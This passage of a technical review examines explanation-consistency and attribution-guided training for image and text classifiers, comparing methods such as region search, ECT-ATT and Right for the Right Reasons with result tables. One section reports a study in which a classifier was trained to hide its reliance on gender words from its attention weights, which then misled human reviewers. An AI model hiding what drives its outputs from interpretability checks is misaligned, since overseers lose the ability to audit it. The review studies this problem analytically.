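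Comprehensiveness was also less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. On Amazon pantry reviews, it fell from 0.31 to 0.14 for attention and from 0.25 to 0.17 for Integrated Gradients, but rose from 0.15 to 0.52 for DeepLift. So whether training has made a model's explanations more faithful can depend on the attribution method.

REGEX also made explanations more stable across training runs. When Li and colleagues trained the model from four different random starting points, the overlap between the top 25% of words in any two versions averaged 0.49, compared with 0.36 for ordinary training.

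### Aligning evidence found by search

If a heatmap isn't faithful, training a network to make its heatmaps consistent may leave the evidence it really uses as inconsistent as before. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to methods that align gradient-based maps such as Grad-CAM. It proposes instead aligning the image regions that a search finds to be sufficient for the prediction.

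Their method uses an existing search procedure called LIMA, and one training step works as follows:

1. Divide the image into 16 regions and start from a blank image. At each stage, add the region that most increases a score with three parts: the predicted class's probability from the selected regions, the network's overall confidence, and how little probability remains when those regions are removed from the full image.
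2. Stop when the selected regions alone give the predicted class a probability of 0.7. The result is an ordered list of regions.
3. Use the list only if the network classified the image correctly and confidently and the selected regions cover a small enough area.
4. Flip the image or transform it in some other way, and move the listed regions to match.
5. Train the network so that, at each stage, the matching region scores higher than every other candidate by a set margin, and so that the final selection again passes the stopping threshold.

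Suppose the matching region scores 0.60, two other candidates score 0.55 and 0.72, and the margin is 0.1. The first candidate's penalty is 0.05 because it scores less than 0.1 below the matching region, and the second's is 0.22 because it scores above the matching region. The ranking loss for that stage is the average of the two penalties, 0.135. The objective also includes the ordinary classification loss throughout.

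The new loss depends only on the network's outputs for partly blank images, so it needs no second derivatives. An epoch of ImageNet training took 5.4 hours, the same as with Pillai and colleagues' contrastive Grad-CAM method (CGC), but used 38.9 GB of memory instead of 64.2 GB. To save time, Jiao and colleagues applied the loss only once every 20 steps and considered only four candidate regions at a time.

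They compared the method with CGC and with GC, an earlier method that also aligns gradient-based maps. The networks were vision transformers, so both baselines used Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method suited to transformers, instead of Grad-CAM. The next table gives results on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Stability is the overlap between the regions that LIMA selects before and after a flip, with a deduction when the regions cover most of the image. ViT-L is larger than ViT-B.

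| Network and training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, baseline | 93.60% | 0.14 | 0.4496 | 0.1363 |
| ViT-B, GC | 91.94% | 0.14 | 0.4269 | 0.1002 |
| ViT-B, CGC | 92.60% | 0.13 | 0.4095 | 0.3127 |
| ViT-B, region search | 93.32% | 0.27 | 0.6840 | 0.0515 |
| ViT-L, baseline | 92.18% | 0.15 | 0.4308 | 0.1396 |
| ViT-L, GC | 89.78% | 0.15 | 0.3910 | 0.0855 |
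| ViT-L, CGC | 90.08% | 0.13 | 0.3858 | 0.1264 |
| ViT-L, region search | 91.91% | 0.23 | 0.5494 | 0.0214 |

Aligning the gradient-based maps did not improve the stability of the regions and made insertion worse, but GC improved deletion on both networks. Training on the regions directly nearly doubled stability on ViT-B and greatly improved insertion and deletion, but lowered accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points.

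However, the comparison strongly favours the new method, because LIMA supplies both the training signal and the tests. Training explicitly raises the probability that the selected regions give the predicted class, and the insertion score is the area under the curve of that probability. Deletion uses another part of the same search score. A network trained on partly blank images may also simply become better at classifying them, as the random rankings suggested for REGEX. A random order of regions would be a useful control here too, but the paper's table does not include one.

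GC and CGC may well have stabilised the Grad-ECLIP maps they trained on, but this table doesn't measure that. The results show that any such stability did not carry over to the regions LIMA finds. This supports Jiao and colleagues' objection if LIMA's regions are closer to the evidence the network actually uses, as they argue from earlier tests of LIMA. The baselines also used a learning rate four times as high as the new method's, which could explain some of their lower accuracy.

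The choice of search score matters as much as the decision to use a search. Without the part of the score that measures what remains after removal, stability on ViT-B fell to 0.05 and insertion to 0.21, both well below the baseline without alignment. The weight of the loss mattered much less, since a tenth of the chosen weight still gave a stability of 0.29. The reporting is somewhat doubtful because the paper gives three different areas (24.5%, 31.0% and 37.0%) for what appear to be the same network's explanations.

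Grad-ECLIP, a different attribution method, gave mixed results. Jiao and colleagues measured how well explanations matched boxes people had drawn around objects, which tests location rather than faithfulness. One score counts how often the explanation hits the box, and the other measures how much of the explanation falls inside it. On ViT-B, the LIMA scores rose from 0.82 to 0.89 and from 0.55 to 0.68. With Grad-ECLIP, the first score fell from 0.866 to 0.864 and the second rose from 0.740 to 0.750. On ViT-L, both Grad-ECLIP scores rose, from 0.49 to 0.56 and from 0.45 to 0.51, but CGC scored slightly higher on both.

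Accuracy on the full ImageNet dataset doesn't depend on an attribution method, so it is a fairer test of whether alignment improves the network. The table gives results for ViT-B. Corruption error is the error on images with added noise, blur, bad weather and similar damage. ObjectNet contains images of objects in unusual positions and settings, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that are especially hard for classifiers. R2ET and Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training (EGAT) were described earlier.

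| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption error (lower is better) | ObjectNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 81.44% | 40.86 | 36.13% | 16.00% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.15% | 42.03 | 36.55% | 19.59% |
| GC | 82.51% | 39.78 | 38.78% | 18.13% |
| CGC | 82.50% | 38.98 | 39.12% | 19.65% |
| Region search | 82.58% | 38.75 | 40.87% | 21.09% |
| R2ET | 77.18% | 47.05 | 32.17% | 9.69% |
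| EGAT | 78.78% | 50.61 | 36.69% | 14.36% |

Region search did best in every column, but GC and CGC also helped. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, CGC lowered the corruption error by 3.05 points and region search by 3.28, so most of this benefit doesn't require the more faithful evidence. Either aligning an imperfect map is enough to regularise the network, or gradient-based maps reflect more of the real evidence than they appear to in the LIMA tests. Region search had its clearest advantages over CGC on ObjectNet (1.75 points) and ImageNet-A (1.44 points). On clean images, the three alignment methods differ by at most 0.08 points, less than the sampling error.

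Part of the gain depends on aligning the order in which the search selects regions. Training only on the final selection lowered accuracy on noisy images from 53.1% to 45.5%, but lowered it by no more than 1.5 points on images damaged in other ways.

Jiao and colleagues also tested two convolutional networks on images they had cropped, rotated, warped or shrunk. Average accuracy on these images rose by 0.55 points for a ResNet-50 and by 0.33 for a ConvNeXt-B, while clean accuracy fell by 0.12 and 0.30. The ConvNeXt-B did slightly worse on cropped and rotated images. Jiao and colleagues compared the method only with a baseline in these tests, not with GC or CGC, so the results don't show whether faithful evidence caused the improvement.

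## Whether consistency stops a model using the wrong features

An explanation can be stable and faithful and still show a network relying on the wrong evidence. According to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs, have a watermark in the lower left corner. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a classifier that had learned to use this watermark. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers edited the watermark out, and it predicted "horse" when they added the watermark to a picture from another class.

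That classifier was of an older type, and a deep network in the same study mostly responded to the objects themselves. But deep networks can also learn to use the wrong features. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) finds that the image network VGG16 uses watermarks in Chinese characters to predict the ImageNet class "carton".

Small perturbations can't correct this. Suppose the letters are 100 brightness levels (out of 255) lighter than the background. Changing every pixel by up to 8 levels leaves them at least 84 levels lighter, so the watermark stays legible. If the heatmap highlights it before and after the change, the explanation consistency loss is close to zero. The heatmap is also correct, because the watermark decides the prediction. A person looking at the heatmap might notice the problem, but the loss does not penalise it.

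### What the perturbation has to change

A consistency loss can discourage a spurious feature only if the perturbation disturbs that feature and leaves the real one intact. Let x₁ be 1 if a picture shows a horse, x₂ be 1 if it has the watermark, and the score for "horse" be S = x₁ + 3x₂. Removing the watermark from a horse picture gives an output consistency loss of 9, as removing the grass did in the cow example. But removing the horse and keeping the watermark gives a loss of 1, and reducing that loss would train the network to ignore horses.

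An explanation consistency loss penalizes the model only if the attribution also changes when the input does. In the cow example, the input gradient stays the same, so the ECT-SM penalty is zero. Gradient times input changes from (1, 3) to (1, 0), so its penalty is 9.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses what happens when the perturbations only partly meet the condition. The analysis covers a linear classifier trained on edited examples with their original labels, not one trained with an explanation loss. If the edits make a spurious feature random, the classifier gives it no weight, but any spurious feature the edits miss keeps its influence.

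Fixing one spurious feature can make some predictions worse. Suppose the real feature adds 2 to the correct class's score. A watermark adds 1 if it points to the correct class and subtracts 1 if it doesn't, and the background adds or subtracts 2.5 in the same way. With a helpful watermark and a misleading background, the total is 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5, and the classifier is right. After training on edits that randomise the watermark, the classifier ignores the watermark, so the total is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and it is wrong. Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst combination of features never falls as the edits cover more features, though accuracy on other combinations can.

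Edits that damage the real feature are another risk. Suppose the real feature matches the label 95% of the time, and the one spurious feature that the edits miss matches it 80% of the time. By Alavi's formula, the spurious feature outweighs the real one if more than about 17% of the edits damage the real feature. The limit is much lower if both features match the label in every training example. In one simulation, a single damaging edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero.

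### Attention weights as the explanation

ECT-ATT, the text version of explanation consistency training, uses larger perturbations because it replaces whole words. It replaces some of the most attended words with others chosen at random from the same text, and penalises the squared change in the attention weights. The network computes attention directly from the word vectors, so a word's attention score depends only on the word itself.

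Suppose a four-word text has the attention weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and the perturbation replaces the first word with a copy of the second. All four weights then become 0.25. The penalty is the sum of the squared changes, 0.45² + 3 × 0.15² = 0.27. It would have been zero if the original weights had been equal. The network can therefore easily reduce the penalty by spreading its attention evenly, so the loss discourages it from concentrating on any one word, whether that word is "she" or "surgery".

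### Surgeons and physicians

Han and colleagues tested ECT-ATT on a task from *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019). The network reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. More than 80% of the surgeons in the original data were men. Pruthi and colleagues strengthened the link between gender and occupation by removing 90% of the female surgeons and 90% of the male physicians who weren't surgeons.

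Han and colleagues trained on 100 labelled and 17,529 unlabelled biographies and tested on 5,037 others. They made a second version of the test set without gender words, for example by replacing "he" and "she" with "they", and "Mr." and "Ms." with "M.". The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, in per cent, and its spread.

| Training | Original test | Gender words removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
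| Labelled data only | 92.64 ± 1.99 | 72.68 ± 3.56 | 19.96 |
| VAT | 74.94 ± 2.56 | 74.31 ± 2.72 | 0.63 |
| ECT-ATT | 94.00 ± 0.99 | 77.76 ± 3.07 | 16.24 |
| ECT-hybrid | 89.38 ± 2.82 | 79.94 ± 2.48 | 9.44 |

Without gender words, ECT-ATT was 5.1 percentage points more accurate than training on labelled data alone, and ECT-hybrid was 7.3 points more. If the spreads are standard deviations, the standard errors of these gains are about 2.1 and 1.9 points, so both gains are probably real. ECT-ATT's lead over VAT, the output consistency method, is less convincing, at 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.8.

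But ECT-ATT still relied heavily on gender. It lost 16 points without the gender words, compared with 20 for ordinary training. It was also slightly more accurate than ordinary training on the original test, so some of its gain may be a general benefit of learning from unlabelled texts.

The two methods with an output consistency loss had the smallest drops. This suggests that the output loss did more to reduce the dependence on gender, as it would in the horse example. But a small drop isn't enough on its own, because a network that ignored the text would lose no accuracy when the gender words disappeared. VAT's accuracy was low on both tests.

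ECT-ATT's gain may also depend on which words the perturbation replaced. When Pruthi and colleagues trained a network of the same design on the full set of labels, 51% of its attention went to gender words, which made up only 6.5% of the text. If the networks trained by Han and colleagues behaved similarly, replacing the most attended words would often have removed the gender words and kept the medical ones, which is when consistency can help. In a dataset where the network already attended mostly to the right words, the same perturbation would remove them. Replacing random words instead would have shown how much this choice mattered, but Han and colleagues did not report such a test.

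The second test set shows what happens when gender is hidden, but not how a network treats a female surgeon, whose gender words point to the wrong class. The remaining words also contain much more information than any of these networks used, since Pruthi and colleagues reached 93.8% without gender words when they had all the labels.

### Attention can hide what a network uses

Han and colleagues also measured how much attention each network gave to gender words. In the one run they report, VAT gave these words the most attention in more test biographies than any other method did. The researchers take this as a sign of severe overfitting to gender. Yet removing the words hardly changed VAT's accuracy. Individual predictions may have changed in ways that cancelled out, or the attention weights may have been a poor guide to what the network used.

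Pruthi and colleagues showed how poor a guide they can be. They added a penalty,

−λ log(1 − total attention on gender words),

while still letting the network use those words. In the design that Han and colleagues later used, attention on gender words fell from 51.4% to 1.3%, but accuracy only fell from 96.3% to 96.2%. The network couldn't have stayed that accurate without gender, so it was still using it.

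Networks of this design can compensate by enlarging the vectors of the words they are supposed to ignore. A word's contribution is its attention weight times its vector, so a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2 has the same effect as a weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100. Pruthi and colleagues saw these vectors grow in a related task, predicting gender from biographies. Recurrent networks avoided the penalty differently, by passing information from the penalised words to neighbouring words before computing attention.

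The altered attention also misled people. Three graduate students judged from the highlighted words whether gender had influenced a recurrent network's predictions. They said yes for 66% of predictions with the original attention and for none with the altered attention, although the two versions of the network were about equally accurate.

ECT-ATT's explanation loss also applies only to the attention weights, although the method isn't designed to hide anything. A network could reduce that loss and still rely on gender words by giving them little attention but large vectors. Accuracy without gender words is therefore much better evidence of what ECT-ATT achieved than the attention weights are.

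### Telling the network what to ignore

A more direct approach is to mark the features that shouldn't count. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give each training example a mask A, which is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for the rest. Besides the classification loss and a penalty on large weights, they minimise

λ Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²,

where p_k is the probability of class k. This penalises the size of the input gradient, but only at the masked features. Applied to the score S = x₁ + 3x₂ itself, with the watermark masked, such a penalty would be 9, whereas the explanation consistency loss was zero.

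Ross and colleagues tested the method on Decoy MNIST, in which each handwritten digit has a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. Masking the squares raised test accuracy to about 96%, which matched the same network's accuracy on ordinary MNIST.

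Another version of the method doesn't need masks supplied in advance. It trains a network, masks the features with the largest gradients, trains another network that has to avoid those features, and repeats. An expert can then choose the network with the most sensible explanations. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy, although some later networks went back to using the decoy squares.

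The weight on the explanation penalty, λ, is harder than usual to set, because the validation data normally contain the same spurious feature as the training data. The network with the highest validation accuracy may therefore be the one that relies on that feature most. Instead of choosing λ by validation accuracy, Ross and colleagues recommend making the explanation penalty about as large as the classification loss.

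### Masks on chest X-rays

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) found masks less effective. One task was to detect an enlarged heart, using X-rays from two sources. In training, 90% of the healthy patients came from one source and 90% of the sick patients from the other, and the test set reversed this. A second task, detecting pneumonia, had the same setup, but with two standard X-ray views instead of two sources. The masks covered everything outside the medically relevant area.

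The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. It also gives the overlap between the relevant area and the most important pixels, as measured by the input gradient. An overlap of 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
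| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Scrambled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two logits with respect to pixels outside the relevant area. ActDiff shuffles those pixels and penalises the resulting change in the network's internal activations. It is therefore a consistency loss, and its perturbation nearly meets the condition above. The last row is a control trained only on the shuffled images.

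ActDiff improved the pneumonia AUC the most, from 0.20 to 0.68, but its heatmaps overlapped slightly less with the relevant area than those from ordinary training. GradMask had the best overlap on that task but performed no better than chance, so more overlap was not a reliable sign of a better network. On the heart task, the gains in AUC were small, and no method came close to the 0.93 that ordinary training reached when source and disease were unrelated.

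Viviano and colleagues suggest that a filter the network learns from the relevant area can also respond to similar patterns outside it. The network may also use spurious features inside the area, which the mask doesn't address. The datasets were small and the correlations extreme, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

The formula in Right for the Right Reasons may also have contributed to its poor results. With two classes, the gradient of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. The penalty therefore vanishes when the network gives both classes equal probability (p = 0.5), however much it relies on the masked features, a problem GradMask doesn't have.

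### Making the masked attribution robustly small

As the earlier example of 100x² showed, a gradient that is zero at one input can still be large nearby. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this by penalising the largest masked gradient that any allowed change to the masked features can produce:

ℓ(x) + λ · max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖.

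Here m is the mask and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so only the masked features change and only their gradients count toward the penalty. If a masked feature x adds 100x² to the score and starts at x = 0, the new penalty approaches 20 with ε = 0.1. If the masked gradient stays below δ throughout the allowed range, changing the masked features by up to ε can change the output by at most δε.

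Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways. One takes the worst of several random changes, another searches for the worst change as an attacker would, and the third computes a guaranteed upper limit. Their formulas for all three measure how much the gradient changes from its value at x, not how large it is. Taken literally, the formulas define an explanation consistency loss with the perturbation confined to the mask, which would not penalise a steep linear dependence on a watermark. It is unclear whether the results came from using this quantity or the one in the objective.

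The next table gives accuracy on the group of test images where the model is least accurate. A group can be, for example, one combination of class and spurious feature. IBP-Ex, an earlier method, limits how much the model's output can change when the masked features change.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 85.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
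| IBP-Ex and Right for the Right Reasons | 88.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| New method, random changes | 88.9% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| New method, searched changes | 89.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| New method, guaranteed limit | 94.7% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

Ghitu and colleagues report about 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods, but the gain varied by dataset. Measured by average accuracy across groups, the best version of the new method made 55% fewer errors than the best earlier method on Decoy MNIST, 27% fewer on plants, and 8% fewer on skin lesions. Which version did best also differed between datasets, and some results varied widely between runs. On plants, for example, the version with random changes had a standard deviation of 29 points.

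The method can work when only a fifth of the examples have masks. The quality of the masks matters more than their number, and masks that are too large do the most harm because they also suppress real features. Someone also has to know what to mask. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can identify a patient's sex from a brain scan by features that clinicians generally can't see. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that masking only some of the spurious features may make a network rely more on the others.

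### Consistency between data sources

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, avoid masks by using training data from several sources. (They are a different group from the developers of REGEX.) If tree branches help to identify an animal at one wildlife camera but not at another, comparing the two could show that the branches are unreliable. Their method, DRE, takes two images x and x′ of the same class from different sources and blends them. It then penalises the difference between

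g(τx + (1 − τ)x′) and τg(x) + (1 − τ)g(x′),

where g is the explanation and τ is a random number between 0 and 1. The explanation of the blend should match the blend of the explanations. A second penalty keeps the explanations sparse, because spreading importance evenly over every image would also satisfy the first.

This loss does not require the explanations of x and x′ to agree. If the explanation is the plain gradient, a linear score that depends only on a spurious feature gets zero penalty, as in ECT-SM. So DRE can encourage a network to behave more simply between sources, but its loss doesn't by itself rule out a feature that works in only one source. The supervised loss has to rule out such features, and it can't rule out a watermark that appears in every source.

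Li and colleagues trained on all but one source and tested on the one left out, using the wildlife cameras and object collections that later tests of Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training also used. Average accuracy rose from 46.1% to 53.0% on the wildlife photographs and from 77.5% to 79.5% on the object collections. The strongest competing methods reached 47.9% and 78.5%, but Li and colleagues took most of the competitors' accuracies from an earlier study instead of retraining the networks.

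A further test on one object collection applied the two penalties separately and together. Accuracy on a new source was 74.6% with ordinary training, 78.1% with the consistency penalty alone, 71.2% with the sparsity penalty alone and 80.2% with both. The consistency penalty clearly improved accuracy. But the sparsity penalty alone reduced the measured inconsistency of the explanations by 64%, compared with 9% for the consistency penalty alone, even though it made the network less accurate. Sparsity training shrinks the attributions, so the larger reduction may be another result of the scale problem.
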